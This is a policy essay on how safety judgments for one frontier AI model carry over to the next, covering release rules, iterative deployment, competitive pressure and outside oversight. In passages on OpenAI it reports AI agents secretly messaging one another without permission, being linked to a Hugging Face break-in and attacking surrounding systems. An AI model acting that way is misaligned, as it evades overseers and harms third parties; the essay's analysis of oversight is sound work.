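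A developer may also have to update its report after a serious incident involving a similar model, even if its own model was not at fault. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. That is a long time to keep a model on the market based on a comparison that no longer holds, although a separate rule requires the developer to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

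### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic's policy specifies how different a new model must be before the company has to add to its published risk analysis. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model's abilities and tendencies change the report's analysis. For other new models, the existing analysis stands until the next report, though Anthropic still publishes a system card.

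Earlier versions had numerical thresholds. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required Anthropic to assess a model comprehensively if it was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed this way. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The policy required no further testing of a model that met neither condition. For example, doubling computing power and making training methods one and a half times as efficient would increase effective compute threefold, which is below the compute threshold, while doubling both would reach it.

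Outsiders could in principle check the old trigger more easily, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, and better training can make a model much more capable without using much more compute. The new trigger lets Anthropic respond to what a model can do, but it also leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as significant.

The wording is also weak because it requires Anthropic to discuss a model's tendencies only if the model is significantly more capable. Suppose Anthropic released a model that was no more capable than the last but more inclined to deceive its users. That change alone would not require a discussion. Under the EU rule, a known change of that kind could disqualify the model from carry-over.

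#### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published its discussion of the model's alignment risk the same day. A blogger argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* that the company probably published the discussion late.

The first complaint is about outside access. Anthropic agreed that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, so it had to provide the discussion when it deployed the model publicly. On 7 April it said that it had given access to over 40 organisations. But many of its launch partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks. The policy did not define public deployment, and the blogger saw no principled reason to count access for 40 organisations as public but not the earlier access for some of the world's largest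 technology companies.

This argument seems strong if Anthropic thought that giving 40 organisations access triggered the duty. The company might reply that neither group was the public, and that it published the discussion on 7 April voluntarily. But on that reading, Anthropic could give a powerful new model to dozens of companies without triggering the duty, which would defeat much of its purpose.

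The second complaint is about use inside Anthropic, which the blogger thought was an unclear case. The policy also requires a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic's "determining" that an internal model is in scope, meaning that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Internal use began on 24 February, 42 days before publication. Anthropic missed the deadline if it made that determination in February, but not if it made it after about 8 March or never made it, and the policy set no date by which it had to decide. It is also not obvious that the model was in scope, because Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and people can reasonably disagree about whether the difference was significant.

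The blogger doubted that the delay mattered much, but worried about a company that couldn't follow its own checklist. For carry-over, the loose wording is probably the bigger problem. The previous analysis applies until the developer decides that a new model is different enough, so a developer that is slow to decide can rely on the old analysis for longer.

#### California's version

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies a similar idea to disclosure. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators took part.

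The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial. It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide this, and the assessments they summarise are the ones those frameworks call for. A company whose framework lets an earlier judgment carry over to a similar model can therefore probably rely on that judgment, as long as it reports what it did, which it can do in a system card.

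### Updates, addenda and an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI's recent system cards show that carry-over has become ordinary. When the company released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it published the model's card as an update to the one for GPT-5. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to safety as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

A developer can reasonably reuse safeguards that worked for an earlier model if the dangers are similar, but the developer still needs new evidence that those safeguards are enough for a more capable model.

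OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra, a new model, to an existing system card through an addendum, but gave GPT-6 Cyber its own card. OpenAI chooses between the two formats partly by judging how similar the models are. A model's name is a poor guide to that judgment. Terra shares a version number with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, but OpenAI attached its addendum to the card for the older GPT-6 Astra.

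The best-known case in which a judgment failed to carry over involved two versions of one model. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Readers were puzzled that o1's system card showed it doing worse than its preview version on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier snapshot of the model. He said that the released model was better, and that OpenAI was progressing so fast that it had to write more of these cards.

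In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz called this "really, really, really not okay". OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion and weapons, and a low risk for cyberattacks and acting autonomously. If those ratings came from a weaker version, they could be too low for the model people were using. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risks, and Mowshowitz pointed out that a release decision needs an upper bound. He assumed OpenAI had repeated the tests on the final version but couldn't confirm it. When he asked the company which results applied to the released model, it gave him no substantive answer in the two days before he published.

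Roon's defence was that the tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous and shouldn't be treated as a measure of its full ability. That could be a good defence if the checkpoint was far below the danger level and the final version was only slightly more capable, because reviewers would then have a safety margin. But they would need to know how large the margin was and how much the model had improved, and by Mowshowitz's account the card didn't even mention that the versions differed.

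Whether the tested model is stronger or weaker than the released one matters more than how much they differ. If a developer tests a stronger version and releases a weaker one, the result on dangerous abilities usually carries over. A reassuring result from a weaker version may be little evidence that a stronger one is safe. Under the EU rule, which came later, OpenAI's o1 checkpoint could not have served as a reference for a released model that scored materially higher. OpenAI could have compared the two versions of o1 with automated tests, as Anthropic later did for Mythos Preview, without repeating every test.

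## The view that a record of safe releases earns confidence

A developer that can't show that its new model closely resembles an old one may still point out that it has released many widely used models and that the harms so far have been small enough to fix. If that record reflects the developer's skill, it may be a reason to trust the next release even when the new model is quite different.

People support this view with two arguments. One is that critics warned about earlier releases and little harm followed, so later warnings deserve less weight. The other, which OpenAI has made for years under the name iterative deployment, is that the developer and the public learn from each release how to handle the next model. Both arguments draw on the release of GPT-2 in 2019.

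### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI published only a small version with 124 million and withheld the larger models and the training data. Its stated reason, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, was that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

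OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse of the models already public and gave the larger versions to research partners who studied particular dangers.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The largest version was nearly twice the size of the 774-million one but scored less than 0.2 points higher, which OpenAI counted in favour of releasing it. But specialists in extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacism and jihadism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about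 95% of the largest model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model on 5 November. By then, withholding the model offered little protection, because two graduate students at Brown University had published a replica of it in August.

### Needless alarm or cheap precaution

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the fear "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had been cautious because it used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI had therefore treated a weak model with "outsized caution" as practice for a dangerous one. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes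 a harsher wording of the same passage, in which the caution was "disproportionate".

The Brown replica was public for more than two months before the full release and no disaster followed, so defenders of OpenAI's caution can't easily argue that it prevented one. The delay also made outside researchers wait nine months for the largest model, and some of them, including Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science.

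People who generalise from cases like this are judging how far to trust whoever gives the warnings. Suppose an outsider believes that 5% of new models are dangerous and that a group of critics is equally likely to be discerning or jumpy. Either kind would object to 90% of dangerous models, but discerning critics would object to only 10% of harmless ones, and jumpy critics to 80%. If the group objects to a model that proves harmless, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the group is discerning should fall from 50% to about 11%. Before this false alarm, an objection would have raised the outsider's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 10%. Afterwards, the next objection should raise it to only about 6%.

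So it is reasonable to discount the warning, but a 6% chance of danger can still justify a delay or a full reassessment if the possible damage is large enough.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, defends the model's gradual release as a precaution with little downside. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its history. According to The Decoder, he sees the gradual release of GPT-2 as already an example of iterative deployment. He accepted that publishing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but said nobody could have known that in February 2019. He also worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that a company would keep releasing models unless somebody could demonstrate an imminent danger.

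Brundage seems to be right in this dispute. If a company waits because it sees a 10% chance of serious misuse, and no serious misuse follows, that doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, because this was always the likelier outcome. Critics would have to show that 10% was too high an estimate given what the company knew, or that the drawbacks of waiting were too great.

GPT-2 may also be a poor guide to warnings on other subjects. In 2019 people worried about what somebody might do with fluent text. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. A sceptic can still doubt that criminals would get past the safeguards, but not that the model can produce such attacks.

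Altman does not extend the argument that far. In the same essay, he expects AI systems to become increasingly hard to predict and favours "erring on the side of caution" until there is evidence for relaxing a restriction. He thinks GPT-2 mattered mainly because it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the most important things the company has worked out.

### What a release can teach

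OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted.

The 2025 statement explains this view most fully. If AI becomes powerful suddenly, experience with weak systems is of limited use, and developers can only practice for that moment. If it improves in many steps, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI argues that in this second case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A company that released nothing until it was sure of safety would miss the experience it needed to reach that confidence.

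The public also learns from releases. People get time to adjust to each level of ability before the next arrives, and governments can see what they need to regulate. Altman adds that defenders can use models with strong hacking skills to fix widely used software. Shortly before the release of Astra, he said that the world needs to understand "how models perform in the real world", according to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*.

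After releasing a model, developers learn how people use it, how they try to abuse it, and what it does that nobody expected. They can turn this into tests of its successor. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult requests taken from the use of its products. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Monitors in the simulation flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a history of use, the company would have had to guess what realistic tasks look like.

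Safeguards improve in the same way. OpenAI first released a model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and reports that it strengthened the protections at each later launch. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of hacking in the model's internal activity. For Astra, it improved the detection of abuse spread over several conversations.

Iterative deployment is a better argument for confidence than a count of safe releases. An uneventful release adds to that count but gives the developer few new tests. The case for iterative deployment is strongest when something goes wrong on a small scale and the developer finds it.

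OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, whereas older controls had checked one action at a time. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

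Here "deployment" meant use by the company's own staff, and OpenAI has since moved the doctrine further in that direction. In September 2026 Altman said that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wanted more attention to development, and said that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from one of its three stages to the next. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases. The tests and methods come from experience with earlier models, but the new model still has to pass every review itself.

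### When failures are hidden, large or late

Developers can learn from releasing a model only if they notice its failures, the failures do limited damage, and the failures happen before the developers release something more dangerous. Critics of iterative deployment doubt that developers can count on any of these conditions.

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its investigators connected the company's own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run had begun leaving one another messages without permission on 12 May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring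 raised the alert that led to the discovery. The early failures were small and visible, but OpenAI did not learn from them in time.

A good record of public releases could not have given much warning either. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, and ran it without the protections that customers' models have. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks surrounding systems during this kind of test. It found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold, so a good public record may mostly reflect those protections.

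The incident that OpenAI called a "warning shot" did limited damage, but releasing models one after another does not ensure that the first serious failure will be small. OpenAI acknowledged in its July account that, as models take on longer and more complex tasks, the failures that tests miss may have greater consequences. If the developer had published the model's weights, it also could not undo the mistake.

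Even when a developer would eventually notice a harm, it may release more models before then. Suppose criminals need a year to plan and carry out an attack with a model's help, and the developer releases a new model every two months. By the time the developer learns that the first model was dangerous, it will have released six more.

The 2025 theory also depends on gradual progress. In an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman pointed to faster improvements between successive models and said his reaction to the Hugging Face incident was "we're in a different league now". He called it OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. If the improvements between models are getting larger, experience with one model covers less of what the next can do. OpenAI had allowed for this in 2025, when it described lessons from earlier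 models as "useful but not definitive".

Defenders of the doctrine reply that a developer can do a lot to keep failures small. It can start with a few users, watch them closely, and keep the ability to pause or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. For more dangerous systems, OpenAI suggests admitting only trusted users, or keeping the AI private and releasing only the tools it produces. Defenders can also argue that secrecy is risky, because laboratory tests never quite match real use, and because a company that kept three generations of models to itself would confront the public with a much larger jump when it released the fourth.

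They also accept that some people will get hurt. In October 2026, Altman said that the world has to accept some "bad things" from AI but should not accept "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). Altman writes in his essay on principles that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company must also build safe systems in the first place.

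This is a good reply for scams, jailbreaks and agents that overstep their instructions, because these usually happen many times on a small scale before they do great damage. It is much weaker for a biological weapon, where the first visible failure might be an epidemic. Altman seems to concede this when he distinguishes bad things from catastrophes, since a company that refuses to accept a catastrophic risk has to rule it out before release. To do that, it has to know in advance which failures could be catastrophic, and in both of OpenAI's cases from the summer of 2026 the models did things that the company had not anticipated in its tests and controls.

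## The view that each release adds pressure to release the next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive had urged the industry to slow down. On 9 November 2026, ten days before its shares began trading, it released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog that is hostile to the company, lists these dates among many that the blogger thinks fit a commercial calendar too well. The blogger admits that the dates don't prove anyone timed the launches. Still, through most of 2026, someone who predicted that Anthropic would soon release another model would usually have been right, even without reading any safety test results.

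According to the fourth position, one release does predict the next, because each adds pressure to release another, and that pressure has little to do with safety. If so, a release is also weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that 80% of a company's finished models meet its safety bar and that it releases 95% of those. Under little pressure, it mistakenly releases 10% of the models that fall short. An outsider who hears of a release can then be about 97% confident that the model met the bar. If pressure raises the rate of mistaken releases to 60%, that confidence should fall to about 86%. Meanwhile, the share of all finished models that the company releases rises from 78% to 88%, which makes the next release easier to predict.

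### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious source of this pressure is money. A popular model brings in revenue, and the company usually commits some of it in advance, for example to data centres. The pressure comes from this spending on the assumption of more success, rather than from success alone. Suppose that delaying the next model costs a company 5% of its sales. If it sells $3 billion a month and has fixed costs of $2.9 billion, the delay turns a monthly profit of $100 million into a loss of $50 million. A company with the same sales and lower fixed costs could wait much more easily.

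Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to test that allegation.

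Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when the company announced that it had delayed training its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It is hard to know how much the announcement contributed. The shares had fallen the week before, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index provider was adding it.

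Rivals add to the pressure to release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in December 2025 in response to Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 the same month, though the timing doesn't show that the code red brought the launch forward. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with such a small lead can lose it by waiting for one more round of tests.

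A game shows why companies might hurry even if they would all do better by waiting. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both wait for better safeguards and 7 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it gains 14 and the other gains 4. Each company gains more by hurrying whatever its rival does, getting 14 instead of 10 if the rival waits and 7 instead of 4 if the rival hurries. So both hurry and gain 7, though each would have gained 10 if both had waited.

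Amodei accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks it can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game above, this would be like reducing the 14 that a company gains by hurrying alone. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that when a company races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices, it makes the others race too.

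If a company considers only how much danger its model adds to what is already available, including rivals' models, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1%, and every company will release any model that adds no more than half a percentage point. After ten releases, the risk could be 6% even though every company followed the rule.

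Marginal-risk reasoning is sometimes correct. If criminals can already download a model that gives complete instructions for a weapon, withholding a better-guarded model that could give the same instructions might not protect anyone. But in that case, the first release has made the second easier to justify. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its v3.2 model in 2025, apparently without safety testing, Transformer's Shakeel Hashim thought the model was probably not dangerous. He worried more about the excuse it gave American companies: if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, "why not release another?"

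A fixed baseline prevents this kind of drift. OpenAI uses one to decide whether a model has reached its High threshold for biological weapons, comparing the help the model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. But when the company's reviewers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework mentions only other companies' models, so OpenAI can't use its own last release to justify the next, but two companies could still raise the baseline for each other.

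The last source of pressure is habit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Because the shuttles returned safely, engineers and managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, nobody had to knowingly break a rule, because the organisation's idea of what was normal had changed.

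The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argued that companies were coming to rely on the often unreliable output of AI agents because nothing had gone badly wrong so far. He was writing mostly about how companies use AI, but reviewers who decide on releases could make the same mistake. If they approve one model despite an unexplained test result and no harm follows, they may stop regarding that kind of result as a warning.

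Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened. OpenAI's slow response to its agents' unauthorised messages, before the break-in at Hugging Face, might be an example. Its staff may have become used to odd behaviour, or the right people may not have heard about the messages. Vaughan could consult NASA's records to answer such questions, but outsiders rarely have anything comparable for an AI company.

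### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in writing

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competition. He told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

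Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. The careful company also loses the chance to study the most advanced models, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

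Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company out of five might achieve little and might put the careful company out of the race. But under the new policy, the commitment to stop is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to release a model too early. A later Anthropic promise also depended on every rival's cooperation, and Tech Trenches said the company would never have to keep it because one of the rivals would never cooperate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling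 Policy v3*, argues that breaking a promise harms a company even when it has a strong reason to do so, partly because customers and employees then have less reason to rely on its next promise.

OpenAI's framework contains a narrower exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. Its reason is that such a release could greatly increase the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Four conditions apply:

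- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework and could change or drop the clause.

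The fourth condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed the clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's, which is impossible. But one careless company that ignored such rules could still lead all the others to lower their standards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50%, the fourth condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 60%. The second condition should prevent most of that drop if OpenAI applies it strictly, because criminals who could not get what they wanted from the rival's model might get it from OpenAI's. OpenAI itself would judge how much risk the change added, and it would have a commercial reason to find the amount small.

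### Delays that outsiders can't check

Companies reply that they have accepted delays that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for months, and in November it said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the Mythos delay probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

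These decisions count against the simplest form of the fourth position, in which a company always gives in to pressure. They don't refute the more modest claim that pressure makes a release more likely than the safety evidence warrants. A company might resist the pressure when a danger is obvious but give in when the test results are ambiguous.

Sceptics also doubt that outsiders can tell how much a company has given up. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay had happened, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But outsiders can't check how long the company would have waited anyway, for instance because it lacked chips or the model wasn't ready.

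This objection is stronger for a delayed training run than for a withheld model. Customers can see that they can't buy GPT-6.1 Astra, and reporters had learned of the October launch plan. But outsiders still can't see whether OpenAI is using the model internally, or whether it would have sold well. A company could take credit for restraint by announcing a pause on a model it didn't much want to release.

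Amodei largely agrees with the sceptics about promises, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Tech Trenches uses that line to criticise Anthropic's own new rule, which has the company wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt, but Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and has not said that anyone will check the logs.

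### Who could stop a release

The usual proposal for countering this pressure is outside checks. Most of those in place by December 2026 could give the public more information about a release but not prevent it.

| Outside check | Status in December 2026 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Working with Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement | None |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | None |
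| California's law and those modelled on it | California's in force since January 2026 | None; mainly disclosure and checking |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Yes, within the EU and usually after launch |
| Amodei's proposal | No law yet | Yes, before release |

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company, ideally with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

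In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but says they have less access than Altman promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding. METR worked under similar limits at Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

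Evaluators can't veto a release under these arrangements, but they could address part of the sceptics' complaint. An evaluator who had seen the original training schedule could confirm that a company had moved the date and report the reason its staff gave, which would be useful even if the exact dates stayed secret.

The White House accord has a similar weakness because it is legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September. OpenAI says its agreements with evaluators support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. But a company that ignored a bad assessment would mainly risk embarrassment.

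State laws add legal duties. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's Senate Bill 53 combines companies' own disclosures with ways for public bodies to check them. They write that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Such laws can make hiding a danger more expensive, but they don't require a company to get permission before releasing a model.

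A company can also separate the document it writes for the law from the policy it uses to make decisions. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address legal duties in California and Europe, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider practices. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document for California, and he worries that less scrupulous companies could easily satisfy a reporting rule without changing what they do.

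The European Union's powers go further. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before launch, so the Commission will often be deciding whether to remove a model that people already use. It also can't keep a model off the American market.

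#### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants the United States to have the power to stop a release before it happens. In June 2026 he wrote that the release of a frontier model that failed to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In its accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic supported a power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments but warned against heavy-handed regulation.

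The proposal he published in November has five parts. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or commercial release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A significantly more capable new frontier model could not contribute to research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

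A law of this kind would stop both companies from hurrying. That would remove the choice that gains one of them 14 in the game, so a careful company could wait without falling behind. Amodei argues that voluntary standards can't achieve this, because one company that ignores them can endanger everyone. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but Mathur reports that Amodei puts their models six to 12 months behind, so American companies would have some time to spare.

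The waiting period addresses a different pressure. If a new model can speed up research, a company has a reason to use it immediately to develop the next one, before anyone knows the new model well. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. They would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Even that limit would allow a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

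A power to block releases does little if the regulator can't judge the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar plan, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test models before release. The center would need enough staff and equipment to keep pace with every frontier model. The institute thinks that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors.

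Anthropic has also asked for less than this. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The essay comes with no bill, so it is unclear which version the company's lobbyists will now promote.

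In response to the essay, Representative Greg Casar went much further and called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw it permanently.

#### The cost to newcomers

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that frontier companies with large legal teams would write such rules and use them to keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down. Lifland and colleagues concede a similar point, that a regulator who relies on subjective judgments of risk has more room to act maliciously or incompetently.

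The first objection rests partly on the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a challenger with $500 million spends 10%. Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. That would exempt most small companies but not the challenger, the competitor an incumbent would most like to stop. The company proposing the rules has just raised a large sum on the stock market, so it is reasonable to ask who would benefit.

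But a challenger's model can be as dangerous as an incumbent's, and an exemption for smaller companies would let the least experienced developers release frontier models untested. The government could reduce the unfairness by paying for the tests or by charging fees in proportion to revenue. Neither would help with the waiting period, which might hurt a company with one promising model more than a company with five already on sale.

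## How much a run of releases without disaster can show

A developer facing demands for outside testing can answer that none of the many models it has released has caused a catastrophe. Suppose it has released 20, and that a catastrophe means an attack or accident that kills at least a thousand people (both figures are invented). The next release must still carry some risk, even though the observed rate is zero out of 20. If every release carried a 3.4% chance of catastrophe, a developer would have an even chance of getting through 20 without one. Among ten such developers, about five would have a perfect record, and each could cite it in good faith.

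### From a clean record to a number

One way to do better is to find the highest risk that would not make the clean record a surprising stroke of luck. Say that every release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding one on a single release is 1 − *p*, and the chance of avoiding one 20 times in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. If *p* is 5%, that comes to 36%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. If *p* is 10%, it comes to 12%, and if *p* is 14%, to about 5%. Statisticians conventionally stop at 5% and call the result the 95% upper bound. For *n* releases, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

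*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 20 releases without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk per release is 13.9%. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound. If the true risk were above 13.9%, fewer than 5% of developers would get through 20 releases without a disaster.

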